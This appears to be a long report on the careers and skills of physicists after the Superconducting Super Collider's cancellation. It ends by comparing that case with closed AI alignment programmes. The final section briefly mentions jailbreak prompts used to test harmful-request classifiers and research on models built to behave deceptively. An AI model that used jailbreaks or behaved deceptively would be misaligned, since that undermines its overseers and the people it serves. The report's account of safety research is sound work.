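For many particle physicists, moving into computing was less of a change than moving into banking. By 1990, a large collider experiment depended on fast electronics, simulations, networks of workstations and programs that hundreds of people shared. Physicists did much of the work on these systems themselves, and companies needed some of the same skills.

### Choosing which collisions to keep

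The SSC's detectors would have had to discard almost all of their data. Bunches of protons would have crossed every 16 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to produce 100 million collisions a second. The SSC Laboratory's *Superconducting Super Collider* (1994), a technical record that staff compiled as they were leaving, estimated that at most one collision in a billion would produce a Higgs boson. Only about one Higgs in a thousand would decay into two photons, one of the easiest signs to recognize. At best, one such decay would occur in a detector about every three hours.

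Each crossing would have produced about one megabyte of data. Saving the data from every crossing would have filled a petabyte (a million gigabytes) in about 17 seconds, but the laboratory planned to store only about a petabyte a year from each large detector. Physicists therefore needed a trigger, a system that decides in real time which collisions to keep.

*Computing and Data Handling Requirements for SSC and LHC Experiments* (Lankford, 1990) explained how a trigger might identify electrons. Custom electronics would make the first selection, using energy measurements from the calorimeter. An electron usually stops in the calorimeter's inner part, while particles made of quarks tend to go deeper. The electronics would check whether a small area of the inner part had absorbed at least 20 to 40 billion electron volts, and whether the part behind it had absorbed less than about a fifth as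 much. With a threshold above 20 billion electron volts, this would leave fewer than 10,000 of the original 100 million collisions a second. Requiring a charged particle's track to point at the same area would remove about nine-tenths of those.

No circuit could finish these checks in 16 nanoseconds, so the electronics had to start on each new crossing before finishing the earlier ones. In SDC's design, the data waited in temporary storage for up to four microseconds, during which another 250 crossings would take place.

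More flexible processors would then have 10 to 100 microseconds for each remaining candidate. They would check that little energy had landed around the electron, because an electron inside a spray of other particles was less likely to be interesting. This would leave fewer than 100 electron candidates a second. The detector would also be looking for other particles, so the total might be several hundred a second.

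Finally, a "farm" of ordinary commercial processors would examine the full data from each surviving collision. Their programs would compare the electron's track with the energy it had deposited and reject electrons that came from less interesting processes. Lankford expected a few tens of collisions a second to remain after this step. He allowed each collision the amount of processing that a VAX-11/780, a common minicomputer of the late 1970s, could do in about 1,000 seconds. With 100 collisions arriving every second, the farm would need the power of 100,000 VAXes.

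Physicists could not recover a collision that the trigger had rejected by mistake. *Conceptual Design of the SDC Trigger* (Lankford, Contreras and colleagues, 1991) therefore proposed keeping a small sample, perhaps 5%, chosen with one of the tests relaxed or removed. Suppose the trigger kept one in 20 of the candidates that failed only the test for nearby energy. If physicists later found 10 genuine electrons among those it kept, they could estimate that the test was rejecting about 200.

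### Similar work in industry

The fast electronics was most like the equipment telephone companies used to route traffic through their networks. SDC's designers were already studying high-speed switches and optical fibre systems from the communications industry. A physicist who had worked on the electronics could plausibly have gone on to design chips or network equipment.

Programming the more flexible processors was more like programming the small computers inside medical scanners or factory machines, which also have to respond quickly and reliably. Lankford reported that physicists were investigating commercial image processors for this stage. They were also trying neural networks, programs that learn to recognize patterns from examples.

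Running the farm was like running a large website, because both involve dividing independent tasks among many cheap computers. The statistical checks also had commercial uses. For example, a credit card company that blocks suspicious payments needs to know how many of them were genuine, and can find out by letting a few through.

These comparisons show only that the tasks were similar, not that companies hired physicists to do them. A single physicist was also unlikely to know the whole system. The 1991 design had 36 authors at eight institutions. Someone who had spent three years on the calorimeter electronics might have had little to offer a company that needed server software.

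### The SSC's own computers

Physicists also had to simulate the detectors before building them, because SDC and GEM would each cost about $500 million. Price (1990) estimated in *Report of the SSC Computer Planning Committee* that they needed the computing power of 4,000 VAXes. At the end of 1988, all of American particle physics had the power of less than 1,000. A single user's job could require up to 160 VAXes' worth, more than one workstation could supply. But the simulated collisions were independent, so physicists could divide a job among many computers and combine the results.

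The laboratory opened its Physics Detector Simulation Facility (PDSF) in March 1991. By 1993 it had 32 Sun workstations, 32 Hewlett-Packard workstations and some Silicon Graphics machines. Its total computing power was close to the 4,000 VAXes the committee had recommended, but it had only half the recommended disk space. About 750 scientists around the world used the facility that year, 60 to 80 of them on a typical day.

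To use it, many physicists had to learn Unix, an operating system that ran on computers from many manufacturers. Price's committee warned that only a few groups in particle physics knew Unix and parallel computing, and recommended hiring at least six more people by October 1990. Learning Unix probably made physicists more employable, because it was useful to a much wider range of employers than the systems many had been using, such as VMS, which ran only on one company's computers.

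The laboratory claimed that its computing department had invented this way of linking workstations, and that companies including IBM had since developed similar systems. The claim of invention is probably exaggerated. Price's committee had noted that computer scientists already had extensive experience with Unix, parallel computing and networks of workstations. One of its members, Paul Avery, added that several groups had shown that dividing collisions among cheap processors saved money.

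Physicists also maintained large programs together. SDC's simulation program, SDCSIM, went through several versions over more than two years, and the SSC Laboratory considered it a good example of managing a big software project with contributors in many places. Its coordinators had to combine other people's changes, fix errors and release versions that everyone could use. They could have described this experience to a software company without explaining any particle physics.

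The laboratory's administrative computing was even closer to ordinary business work. Its staff ran a client-server network with commercial databases from Oracle, Sybase and Informix. This helps explain the calls John McGill got from employers.

### From Texas to Berkeley

Some of the SSC's computers went to Berkeley. *About PDSF* (2004), a page from NERSC, the DOE's scientific computing centre there, says that PDSF originally consisted of SSC hardware. Berkeley Lab (2019) dates the move to 1996, more than two years after the cancellation, but adds that the facility was largely rebuilt with new hardware. The new facility kept the initials PDSF but was renamed the Parallel Distributed Systems Facility.

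These accounts are consistent if Berkeley used the old machines for a while before replacing them. NERSC's *1998 Annual Report* describes retiring 32 Hewlett-Packard 735 and 24 Sun Sparc 10 workstations that year. The facility in Texas had 32 Hewlett-Packard machines (735s and a similar model) and 32 Sparc 10s. NERSC doesn't say where the retired computers came from, but such a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If they were the SSC's machines, they lasted about two years at Berkeley before 68 Pentium II processors replaced them.

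PDSF ran until 2019 and analysed data for many experiments, including the Canadian neutrino observatory whose director shared the 2015 Nobel Prize in Physics. The SSC's workstations probably contributed little to this work, because Berkeley had retired them before STAR, the experiment that used PDSF most, was due to start taking data in late 1999.

What happened to the staff is much less clear. Stu Loken, who had an important role in developing PDSF and bringing it to Berkeley, was already there, and had led a computing division since 1988. Berkeley Lab doesn't name anyone who moved from Texas with the computers. Some of the SSC's computing staff may have gone to Berkeley, but the transfer of the machines isn't evidence that they did.

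PDSF later gave several physicists a way into computing. Jeff Porter started using it as a postdoc in the mid-1990s, and NERSC later hired him to help link computers at different sites. Shane Canon, a former experimental physicist, led the development of software that gave each experiment its own computing environment on the shared machines, an early version of the "containers" that companies now use widely. Jan Balewski, another former experimentalist, said that a background in physics helped the staff see when users were asking for something they didn't need. People in these jobs could still use their knowledge of physics, which would have been much less useful at a database company.

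### Software jobs during the internet boom

By the end of the 1990s, companies were competing for physicists. Kirby and Czujko described recruiters who offered signing bonuses and stock options on university campuses and persuaded some students to leave before finishing their PhD research. Some postdocs also left early for high-tech start-ups. *1999 Initial Employment Report* (Mulvey and Langer, 2001) reported 2% unemployment among new physics PhDs in the class of 1998, compared with 6% in the classes of 1993 and 1994.

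The boom extended beyond software. At a conference on optical fibres in March 2000, 184 employers advertised nearly 3,400 jobs, and only 301 people were looking for one. The jobs spanned all degree levels, and many would have suited a laser physicist better than a particle physicist.

Roughly 380 new physics PhDs a year, at most, went straight into software in the late 1990s. American universities awarded 1,323 physics PhDs in the 1997–98 academic year. About half of new PhDs in this period found potentially permanent jobs, and 57% of the class of 1998 who did so worked mainly outside physics. That comes to about 380 people in software, engineering, finance and every other field. Czujko listed software as one of the main destinations, so it may well have attracted 100 or more a year, but the number can't have been close to 380 because engineering was also a major destination.

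This estimate is based on first jobs, so it doesn't count people who moved into software later. That matters especially for particle physicists, because most of those who earned PhDs in 1997 and 1998 took postdocs first, whereas most new PhDs in optics and in the physics of solids and liquids went straight into potentially permanent jobs.

Some physicists also couldn't find the work they wanted, despite plenty of vacancies. Even in the class of 1998, two-fifths of those who took postdocs said they couldn't find a suitable permanent job. Many probably wanted to do research and wouldn't have considered a job writing business software suitable.

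### Getting a first job in software

Software was probably easier for physicists to enter than finance. A physicist who had spent years writing programs could show an employer working code, but a new quant also had to learn finance. Competition from new computer scientists was also limited. Kirby and Czujko noted that the 1997 class of computer science bachelor's graduates was the smallest in 11 years.

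But a physics PhD was less of an advantage in software than in finance. Banks hired quants partly because few other applicants could adapt the equations to new contracts, whereas a company that needed a database could often hire someone with a bachelor's degree. Czujko also warned that physicists were often at a disadvantage in a recession because employers advertised so few jobs specifically for them. In 1995 George Yost was still only hoping for contract work.

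Some of what physicists knew about computing was also out of date or too specialized. Price's committee had insisted that the SSC's new computers run Fortran 77, because physicists had so many programs written in it. Experience with Fortran was useful in engineering and scientific computing, but few companies building websites would have wanted it. Physicists also relied on CERNLIB, a collection of programs for simulation, statistics and graphics that probably every university physics department used. A programmer who knew it well had learned to work with a large body of other people's code, but would seldom have needed CERNLIB itself outside physics.

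### What people who left said later

Particle physicists who left the field many years after the SSC's cancellation also found their computing skills useful. *Snowmass 2013 Young Physicists Science and Career Survey Report* (Anderson, Asaadi and colleagues, 2013) describes an online survey run from April to July 2013, before a meeting to plan the future of American particle physics. Only 74 of the 1,112 responses came from people who had trained in the field and left for jobs outside academia.

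These 74 people named programming, data analysis and statistics as the most valuable skills they had learned in particle physics. They rated speaking and technical writing almost as highly. The overwhelming majority were very happy in their new field, and 57% had not looked for an academic job before entering it. They worked an average of 50 hours a week, while those still in academia reported 49.

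The 74 respondents weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the 57% figure would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Young particle physicists organized the survey and promoted it mainly within the field, so they were more likely to reach former colleagues who had stayed in touch. People who left bitterly or had been unemployed for a year may have been less likely to see the survey or want to answer it, so the satisfaction figures are probably too high. The ranking of skills is more believable, because people who disliked their new jobs could still have needed programming to do them.

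The survey asked people what field they now worked in, but Anderson and colleagues didn't report how many were in software. To find more people who had left, they asked senior scientists at the meeting for the contact details of former colleagues. This could have enlarged the sample, but it would still have missed anyone whose old colleagues no longer knew where they were.

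## What do specialists and their field lose when they change subject?

A physicist who left the SSC for a software company could lose the use of years of specialised knowledge and still get a pay rise. How much physicists lost by moving depended on how many of their skills the new employer could use and how badly it wanted them. There is no salary data for the SSC's physicists, so the best evidence comes from other people who lost a job, a grant or a research field, though some of them had much more in common with the SSC's physicists than others.

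### A simple model of the loss

Suppose a physicist earns $60,000 a year at the laboratory. Of this, $40,000 pays for general skills such as mathematics and programming, and $20,000 pays for specific skills, such as knowing how superconducting magnets fail. Call these two parts G and S. Let d be the distance to the new job, from 0 for the same work to 1 for work that uses none of the specific skills. Let p be the demand for the physicist's skills in the new job market, where p = 1 means that employers there pay as much for a given skill as the SSC did. The new salary is then

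W = p[G + (1 − d)S].

All the numbers here are invented, but they show how distance and demand work together:

| New job | d | p | New salary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another accelerator laboratory | 0.2 | 1.0 | $56,000 | −7% |
| Another accelerator laboratory, when few are hiring | 0.2 | 0.8 | $44,800 | −25% |
| Business software, with ordinary demand | 1.0 | 1.0 | $40,000 | −33% |
| Business software, during a boom | 1.0 | 1.6 | $64,000 | +7% |

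In the last case, the physicist loses all $20,000 in pay for specific skills but earns $4,000 more than before, because the software company pays 60% more for general skills. The physicist would break even if it paid 50% more (p = 1.5). The second case is closer to the situation of someone seeking another physics job in early 1994, when the jobs most similar to their old one were also the scarcest.

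The physicist isn't necessarily better off for earning more. If the $64,000 job was already available in 1992 and the physicist stayed in Waxahachie anyway, then working on the collider must have been worth at least $4,000 a year to them on top of their salary, and the pay rise would at best make up for losing that work. If they hadn't known about such jobs, the cancellation could have left them better off.

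The model leaves out the months of searching and retraining, and it assumes that people are paid only for their skills. It also compares the new salary with the old one, when the better comparison is with what the person would be earning by now if they had kept their job.

### Workers who lost long-held jobs

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) made that comparison in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, using state earnings records from Pennsylvania. They followed people who had worked for one firm since at least 1974 and left it between 1980 and 1986, after the firm had cut its workforce by 30% or more. Because the cuts were so deep, most of these people probably lost their jobs rather than resigned. The comparison group stayed with a single employer throughout.

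Workers displaced at the end of 1981 had earned an average of $21,868 a year in the late 1970s, in 1987 dollars. In 1986 they earned $19,759, about 10% less, while the pay of people who kept their jobs had risen by about $3,100. If the displaced workers' pay had risen by the same amount, they would have earned about $5,200 more, so their loss was equivalent to 24% of their earlier pay. Across the whole sample, people were still losing about 25% of their 1979 earnings five years after leaving, and even those who found work in the same industry lost heavily.

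These estimates exclude about a quarter of the people who left, because they never again had recorded earnings in Pennsylvania. Some had probably moved away and others were probably out of work. Counting all of them as earning nothing would have raised the estimated loss by about 15 percentage points.

The Pennsylvania workers' 25% loss would be a poor estimate of what the SSC's physicists lost, because the two groups had little in common. Three-quarters of the Pennsylvania workers had worked in manufacturing, and losses were especially large in heavily unionised industries, where pay depended on more than skill. Nobody could have worked at the Texas laboratory for six years before the cancellation, since the design group in Berkeley was still drawing up the plans in 1988. Physicists' specific skills were also tied more to their field than to one employer.

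Economists also disagree about why such losses last. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020), in *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses*, report that among people who lost jobs in the Great Recession, losing an employer that paid unusually well explained only 11% of the fall in earnings. The main remaining explanations are the loss of specific skills and the loss of a job that happened to suit the person well. *Why do earnings fall with job displacement*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, argues that specific skills can't be the whole explanation. It also cites several studies that cast doubt on whether job loss itself causes large, lasting losses.

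People may also carry more skills from one occupation to another than their job titles suggest. Gathmann and Schönberg (2010), in *How general is human capital?*, compared occupations by the tasks people do in them. They found that workers tend to move to occupations with similar tasks, and more so as they gain experience. We would expect this if experienced people have more to lose by moving to very different work.

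In the example, suppose a detector physicist spends 40% of their time on programming and data analysis, 30% on building equipment, 20% on writing and presenting, and 10% on managing people, while a quant spends 60%, 0%, 25% and 15% on the same tasks. Adding up the smaller share for each task gives an overlap of 70%, so d is 0.3 rather than 1. With ordinary demand, the new salary would be $54,000, a loss of 10% instead of a third. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because "programming" covers both a collider's trigger and a bond model, and someone good at one still has much to learn about the other.

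The tasks a person has learned to do still matter a great deal for pay. In a 2007 working paper, Gathmann and Schönberg attribute at least 40% of university graduates' wage growth over ten years to skill at particular tasks. If a graduate's salary rose from $40,000 to $60,000 in that time, at least $8,000 of the increase, or 13% of the new salary, would be at risk in a job with none of the same tasks. This estimate excludes anything the person learned during a PhD.

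### Research staff whose grants were interrupted

Medical research offers a closer parallel for postdocs and technicians who were paid from SSC grants. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied university laboratories whose main type of grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) expired and was then renewed. More than a fifth of these renewals came over 30 days late. Tham and colleagues used university and tax records to compare staff in the laboratories with late renewals to people whose funding had continued without a gap.

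In laboratories with only one such grant, a late renewal made staff three percentage points more likely to stop working in the United States, an increase of almost 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. For graduate students and postdocs, the increase was 6.1 points, while faculty were no more likely to leave their jobs. Of the people who stopped working in the country, about half seem to have moved abroad, and most published less than before.

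People whose funding was interrupted but who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than those whose funding had continued. This estimate is less secure than the one for employment, because it covers only people who had American earnings every year after the gap. Still, it is a reason not to assume that scientists who lose their funding will move to better-paid jobs in industry.

In laboratories with more than one grant, the delay had no measurable effect on people's employment or earnings. Their groups' other experiments gave many SSC professors similar protection, but the two engineers laid off at Harvard had none.

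Funding delays of more than 90 days did no more damage to the NIH laboratories than shorter ones, so the harm seems to come early. One laboratory head remembered a technician who had already taken another job by the time the money arrived. This supports the National Research Council's 1994 warning that Texas had only a few months to keep the SSC's best specialists. The NIH laboratories eventually got their money but the SSC never did, so the effect on people who depended entirely on the collider was probably larger.

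### Researchers who moved to another subject

A scientist who stays in research but changes subject may keep a salary and still have less impact. Hill and colleagues found that the further researchers' new work departs from their earlier work, the less impact it has, an effect they call the "pivot penalty". *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, by Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), presents evidence suggesting that expertise, reputation and professional contacts are tied to the old field.

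*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) mentions other possible explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, and says the benefits of changing subject need more attention. Researchers may also change subject because their earlier work is going badly, in which case some of them would have had less impact even if they had stayed.

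Xiang and colleagues looked for a similar penalty among people who had hardly begun to specialise, using 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at one large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject from the programme. The researchers measured the distance between the two subjects by comparing the text of research abstracts.

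Allowing for grades, test scores and other differences, an average change of subject reduced the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15%, about as much as a grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale would. Once enrolled, the average student who had changed subject was about 11% less likely to graduate at any given time than a similar student who hadn't. The two groups had similar numbers of publications and citations, and those who had changed subject were no more likely to be among the most cited.

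A referee who worked in the new subject seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admissions penalty. The effect was not statistically significant on the main measure of distance, but it was on the two alternatives. Such contacts also helped the Berkeley group when it moved to ATLAS.

The students had chosen to change subject, and they had much less to leave behind than a physicist ten years past the PhD. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2015) studied established researchers who came under sudden pressure to change fields. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and about a third of them settled in the United States. The emigrants were concentrated in certain fields, so some American mathematicians faced many new competitors and others faced almost none. Borjas and Doran compared the two groups using a database of mathematical publications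 divided into 73 fields.

A mathematician who was working in a field before the Soviet arrivals presumably did better there than they would have elsewhere. Suppose their work in that field was worth 100, and work in another field would be worth 95, minus 10 for retraining and finding new collaborators. The mathematician gains by moving only if the value of the original work falls below 85. A small setback won't make anyone switch, so widespread switching is a sign that conditions have become much worse.

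American mathematicians moved out of the fields where Soviet mathematicians were strongest, and new researchers avoided those fields over the following two decades. Mathematicians who changed field took longer to produce their next paper than those who stayed. The delay grew for those who faced the most competition, possibly because many of them were trying to enter the same new areas at once. Experienced and highly productive mathematicians were less likely to switch.

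Of these studies, this study of mathematicians is probably the most relevant to the physicists who stayed in research, because it covers academic specialists in the same country and the same years. The physicists also risked crowding, because hundreds of people from SDC and GEM needed new experiments at the same time. But mathematicians could change field without changing employer or waiting for a detector to be built. A particle physicist who joined the LHC in the 1990s had to wait much longer for results.

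### Physicists who did well in the private sector

Most of this evidence suggests that specialists lose something when they have to move, but many physicists in private companies are well paid and like their work. The American Institute of Physics' *Careers Outside of Academia are Richly Rewarding for PhD Physicists* (2015) describes a survey of 503 physicists working in the American private sector 10 to 15 years after their PhDs. In 2011, more than three-quarters of them earned over $100,000, and many earned more than physicists in universities. Of those surveyed, 85% worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 71% called their work intellectually challenging.

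A smaller share, 61%, thought their job was appropriate for someone with their degree. Among those in finance, who were also well paid, the figure was nearly 80%. Roman Czujko, who led the study, was surprised by how often physicists in finance worked with other physicists. They may have been satisfied partly because many of them did mathematical modelling and simulation, similar to what they had learned in their PhDs.

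The survey divided physicists into eight types of career, which they valued for different reasons. The self-employed liked the flexibility and control over their own success, and government contractors liked the variety of their projects. People in industrial science and engineering often used their knowledge of physics. Those who had later earned law or business degrees used it less, but still relied on their mathematics and approach to solving problems.

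These results can't show what physicists lost by leaving the field, because the survey included only people then working in the private sector. Suppose 100 physicists leave research, and ten years later 75 have good jobs in companies while 25 are out of work, have moved abroad or have taken jobs where nobody thinks of them as physicists. A survey of physicists in American companies would reach many of the 75 and almost none of the 25. It would find high pay and satisfaction even though a quarter of the moves had turned out badly.

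The survey also doesn't compare the physicists' earnings with what they would have earned if they had stayed. In Pennsylvania, that comparison more than doubled the estimated loss. The physicists in the survey received their PhDs between about 1996 and 2001, when companies were competing for technical staff, and many of them chose to leave. Someone who had spent five years designing an SSC detector and needed a job by March 1994 had fewer choices.

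The survey is still good evidence that a physics PhD can lead to a satisfying career outside the field, which makes permanent ruin unlikely for most of the SSC's physicists. It is much weaker evidence about the first few years after the cancellation, when the losses were probably largest.

### What particle physics lost

The field lost people and a machine, and the two losses had different effects. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared similar losses at German university departments. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists in the 1930s, and Allied bombing later destroyed university buildings. Neither loss depended much on how productive a department would otherwise have been, so Waldinger could estimate the effect of each.

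When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted. The same percentage loss of buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered. Dismissing leading scientists did the most damage because they had attracted other good scientists.

Gary Sanders of GEM guessed that 10% of American experimental particle physicists had to leave the field after the cancellation, so the loss may have been similar in size to the one caused by the Nazis' dismissal of scientists. But the Nazis dismissed even eminent scientists, while the SSC's leaders mostly kept or found good posts. The people who left American particle physics were more likely to be young. Losing them would have done less damage at first, though some of them might have become leaders later.

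The comparison probably also understates the importance of the machine. A chemist whose laboratory has been bombed can often work elsewhere until it is rebuilt. No other laboratory had a collider as powerful as the SSC would have been, so even if every SSC physicist had kept a research post, they would have had to wait for the LHC.

The LHC found the Higgs boson, so losing the SSC delayed that discovery rather than preventing it. The SSC would have reached almost three times the LHC's design energy. We don't know whether there was anything to find at those energies, so we can't say how much knowledge the field lost.

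Eight years after the cancellation, many physicists were worried about keeping people in the field. The Young Physicists Panel ran an online survey in July 2001, during a planning meeting at Snowmass, Colorado. Its *Results of the Survey on the Future of HEP* reports 1,508 responses, 857 of them from people without permanent posts. Fewer than 20% of respondents were sure that the field was keeping enough talented physicists. Most thought that a lack of permanent jobs was the main reason young people left.

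The organisers hadn't tried to get a representative sample. The other 80% didn't all think there was a shortage, because "somewhat" was one of the possible answers to the question about keeping talent. All the respondents were also guessing at why other people left. In *Young Physicists' Forum*, a report from the same meeting, Adams, Bishai and colleagues go too far when they cite the survey as showing that most people leave because they can't find a permanent post.

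The forum's discussions with about 100 young physicists are more informative about which skills were disappearing. Participants worried most about losing experimentalists who developed new detectors rather than analysing data, and theorists who worked out what experiments should look for. Adams and colleagues concluded that there was a "serious personnel problem". They noted that the Department of Energy had started a detector research programme the year before, but it had awarded only six grants, worth about $500,000 in total.

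The SSC's cancellation may have contributed to the shortage of detector builders, because those who moved to the LHC had to wait years for the data that would have helped them get permanent posts. But neither the survey nor the forum included questions about the SSC. By 2001, the internet boom had also been drawing people out of physics for several years.

The supply of new students is another reason not to blame everything on the cancellation. Adams and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of American students entering graduate school in physics had fallen by nearly half in ten years. That decline covered all of physics and began before Congress voted to end the SSC. The Young Physicists Panel also noted that plenty of graduate students had answered its survey. The field would have had enough scientists if it could have kept them all, so the shortage of permanent jobs was a bigger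 problem than any shortage of people who wanted them.

Morale was better than these worries suggest. Most respondents said they had stayed mainly out of interest in the science, and Adams and colleagues described the forum's mood as positive. Young physicists were also fairly flexible about where the next collider should be. Those who had grown up in North America were almost evenly divided between building one in the United States and supporting a German project, while their tenured colleagues preferred an American site by three to two. At the forum, an overwhelming majority said the machine didn't have to be in the United States.

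In 2001 Fermilab still had the world's most powerful collider. Ten years later the United States was closing it, and American physicists had to work with CERN to study the highest-energy collisions. The country had lost its lead, and probably also jobs and experience in building large accelerators. Individual physicists who could join ATLAS or CMS lost less. Cancelling the SSC made the loss of national leadership much more likely, but the United States could still have lost its lead later if it had finished the SSC and then built nothing to replace it.

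### Did society gain from the skills released?

Other fields benefited from some of what particle physics lost. Xiang and colleagues mention physicists who moved into biology and helped found molecular biology, and Stephen Blyth credits the "SSC generation" with turning quantitative finance into a subject and a career. On this view, the collider had kept capable people in a crowded field, and its cancellation led them to work where they were needed more.

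Pay gives some support to this argument. If a software company offers $64,000 to a physicist who was earning $60,000, it presumably expects the work to be worth at least that much. But a research salary is a poor measure of what research is worth, because anyone can use the results without paying for them. The move could produce a gain of $14,000 if the physicist's research was worth $50,000 a year to the public, or a loss of $36,000 if it was worth $100,000. Nobody can measure the value of basic physics well enough to choose between those figures.

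The argument also depends on how easily the new employer could have hired someone else. Banks had plenty of other candidates, so hiring one more physicist probably added little. A gain is more plausible at software companies, which were short of good programmers by the late 1990s, but less plausible in the first months of 1994, when people had to take what they could find. The medical researchers whose grants were interrupted ended up earning less, and many stopped working in the country, so losing a research job doesn't reliably move people to more valuable work.

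LIGO is probably the clearest case of a project that gained from the SSC's cancellation, but Barry Barish and Gary Sanders, who moved to it, still had salaries and could afford to wait for work that suited them.

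## What can a cancelled alignment agenda learn from this case?

The best-known alignment programmes to close so far ended for different reasons from the SSC, which closed because Congress stopped funding it. OpenAI broke up a team after its leaders resigned, a university stopped renewing an institute's contracts, and the senior researchers at a nonprofit lost hope in two of their own programmes. The reason for a closure affected where staff could go next, so the SSC is a better guide to some of these cases than to others.

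### How alignment programmes have ended

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to solve the alignment problem. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. OpenAI said its other research groups would absorb the team's work, Quartz reported.

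Those 25 people were much better off than the physicists in Waxahachie, because they still had salaries. But a company can end a research agenda without laying anyone off. Leike said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed, and Fortune reported that OpenAI never gave the team the 20% of its computing power that it had promised. If other groups took over the work with the same shortage of computing power, they may not have done much of it.

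OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times since, though not always by closing a research programme. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that seven people had moved to other teams. Despite its name, that team's job was to promote the company's mission. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes how OpenAI merged safety with research in July, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. A month later, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) relayed a report that the company had broken up the group that assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, so it would be wrong to count it as a closure.

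The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, ended two programmes because its leaders no longer expected them to succeed. In 2017 it had started looking for a new way to build AI that people could align, without relying on the usual methods of machine learning. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the researchers had made mistakes, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved to different experiments. MIRI wasn't short of money, since it had received about $6.4 million that year and didn't hold its usual winter fundraiser.

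The second programme, Agent Foundations, used mathematics to study how an intelligent agent reasons and makes decisions. MIRI says this was its focus from 2013 until the 2017 project began. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had sponsored the team, but came to doubt that it would produce significant results in time. MIRI considered giving the team a new focus, or handling its money and administration while it raised its own funds, but decided to part ways, and the team left at the end of June 2024. Again, MIRI could have afforded to continue. MIRI (2024) projected spending of $5.6 million for the year, near the lower end of its annual spending from 2019 to 2023, which ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million.

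Abram Demski, a member of the team, had been out of work for just over a month when he wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). He had applied for grants and jobs but hadn't yet secured any funding. He expected to continue the same research anyway.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford studied AI safety and other long-term risks. At its peak, just before the pandemic, it had about 40 staff (Sandberg, 2024, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*). In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, part of the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. FHI never spent a large part of the money. The faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and, from 2020, froze hiring and fundraising, so FHI couldn't replace researchers who left. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it wouldn't renew the remaining contracts,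 and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Sandberg worked at FHI and tells its side of the story; the faculty might give a different account. He blames "suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but admits that FHI neglected its relationship with the faculty and made serious mistakes in communicating with the university.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, had a much easier transition when it gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders in 2025. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to describe each list using a few features, in the hope that a person can recognise what each one means.

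Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether these features could help detect users' harmful requests. They compared a classifier that used about 20 autoencoder features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. They trained both on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, which included unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). The probe was almost perfect. The autoencoder classifier learned the training examples but did distinctly worse on the new ones, and training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

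Other groups had found similar problems, so the team turned to comparing different models, studying models built to behave deceptively, and interpreting models that reason before they answer. The researchers changed topics without having to look for a new employer.

### Why the work ended

Few of the SSC's opponents had called its science unworthy, and much of what its physicists knew was still useful at the LHC. A researcher whose method has failed may be in a worse position. The hypothetical physicist described earlier earned $60,000, including $20,000 for specific skills. Another collider laboratory would pay for most of those skills because it could still use them. If they had been skills in a method that nobody trusted any more, the physicist might earn only $40,000, even at a laboratory studying the same problem.

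But showing that a method fails is also a skill. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by another group that tested sparse autoencoders, describes how promising results kept disappearing once the researchers compared them with a strong enough simple method. It concludes that a rigorous negative result is still an important contribution. An employer that needs to know whether its safety methods work should value this skill.

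The verdict on a method can also change. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reported that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial test where the researchers knew the right answers. Yet *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) found that autoencoders can beat simple methods at steering a model's output, a task on which they had earlier done badly. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues) argues that autoencoders may be worse for acting on a concept that researchers have already chosen, but especially good for discovering concepts nobody was looking for, which is a plausible explanation for the mixed results.

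Smith and colleagues' experience fits this explanation. Their autoencoders detected harmful intent poorly, but revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples that could have misled the classifiers. This later work would have been harder if a funder had deleted all the code after the first negative results.

Superalignment and FHI are closer to the SSC, because neither closure shows that the research was failing. Their staff could reasonably expect another organisation to want what they knew. MIRI's researchers couldn't rely on this, because the people who knew their work best had publicly lost hope in it. Their loss of hope doesn't prove that the research was failing, though. In a comment on a later fundraiser by MIRI (2025), an employee said the Agent Foundations team had produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions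 of agency.

### Who else can use the skills

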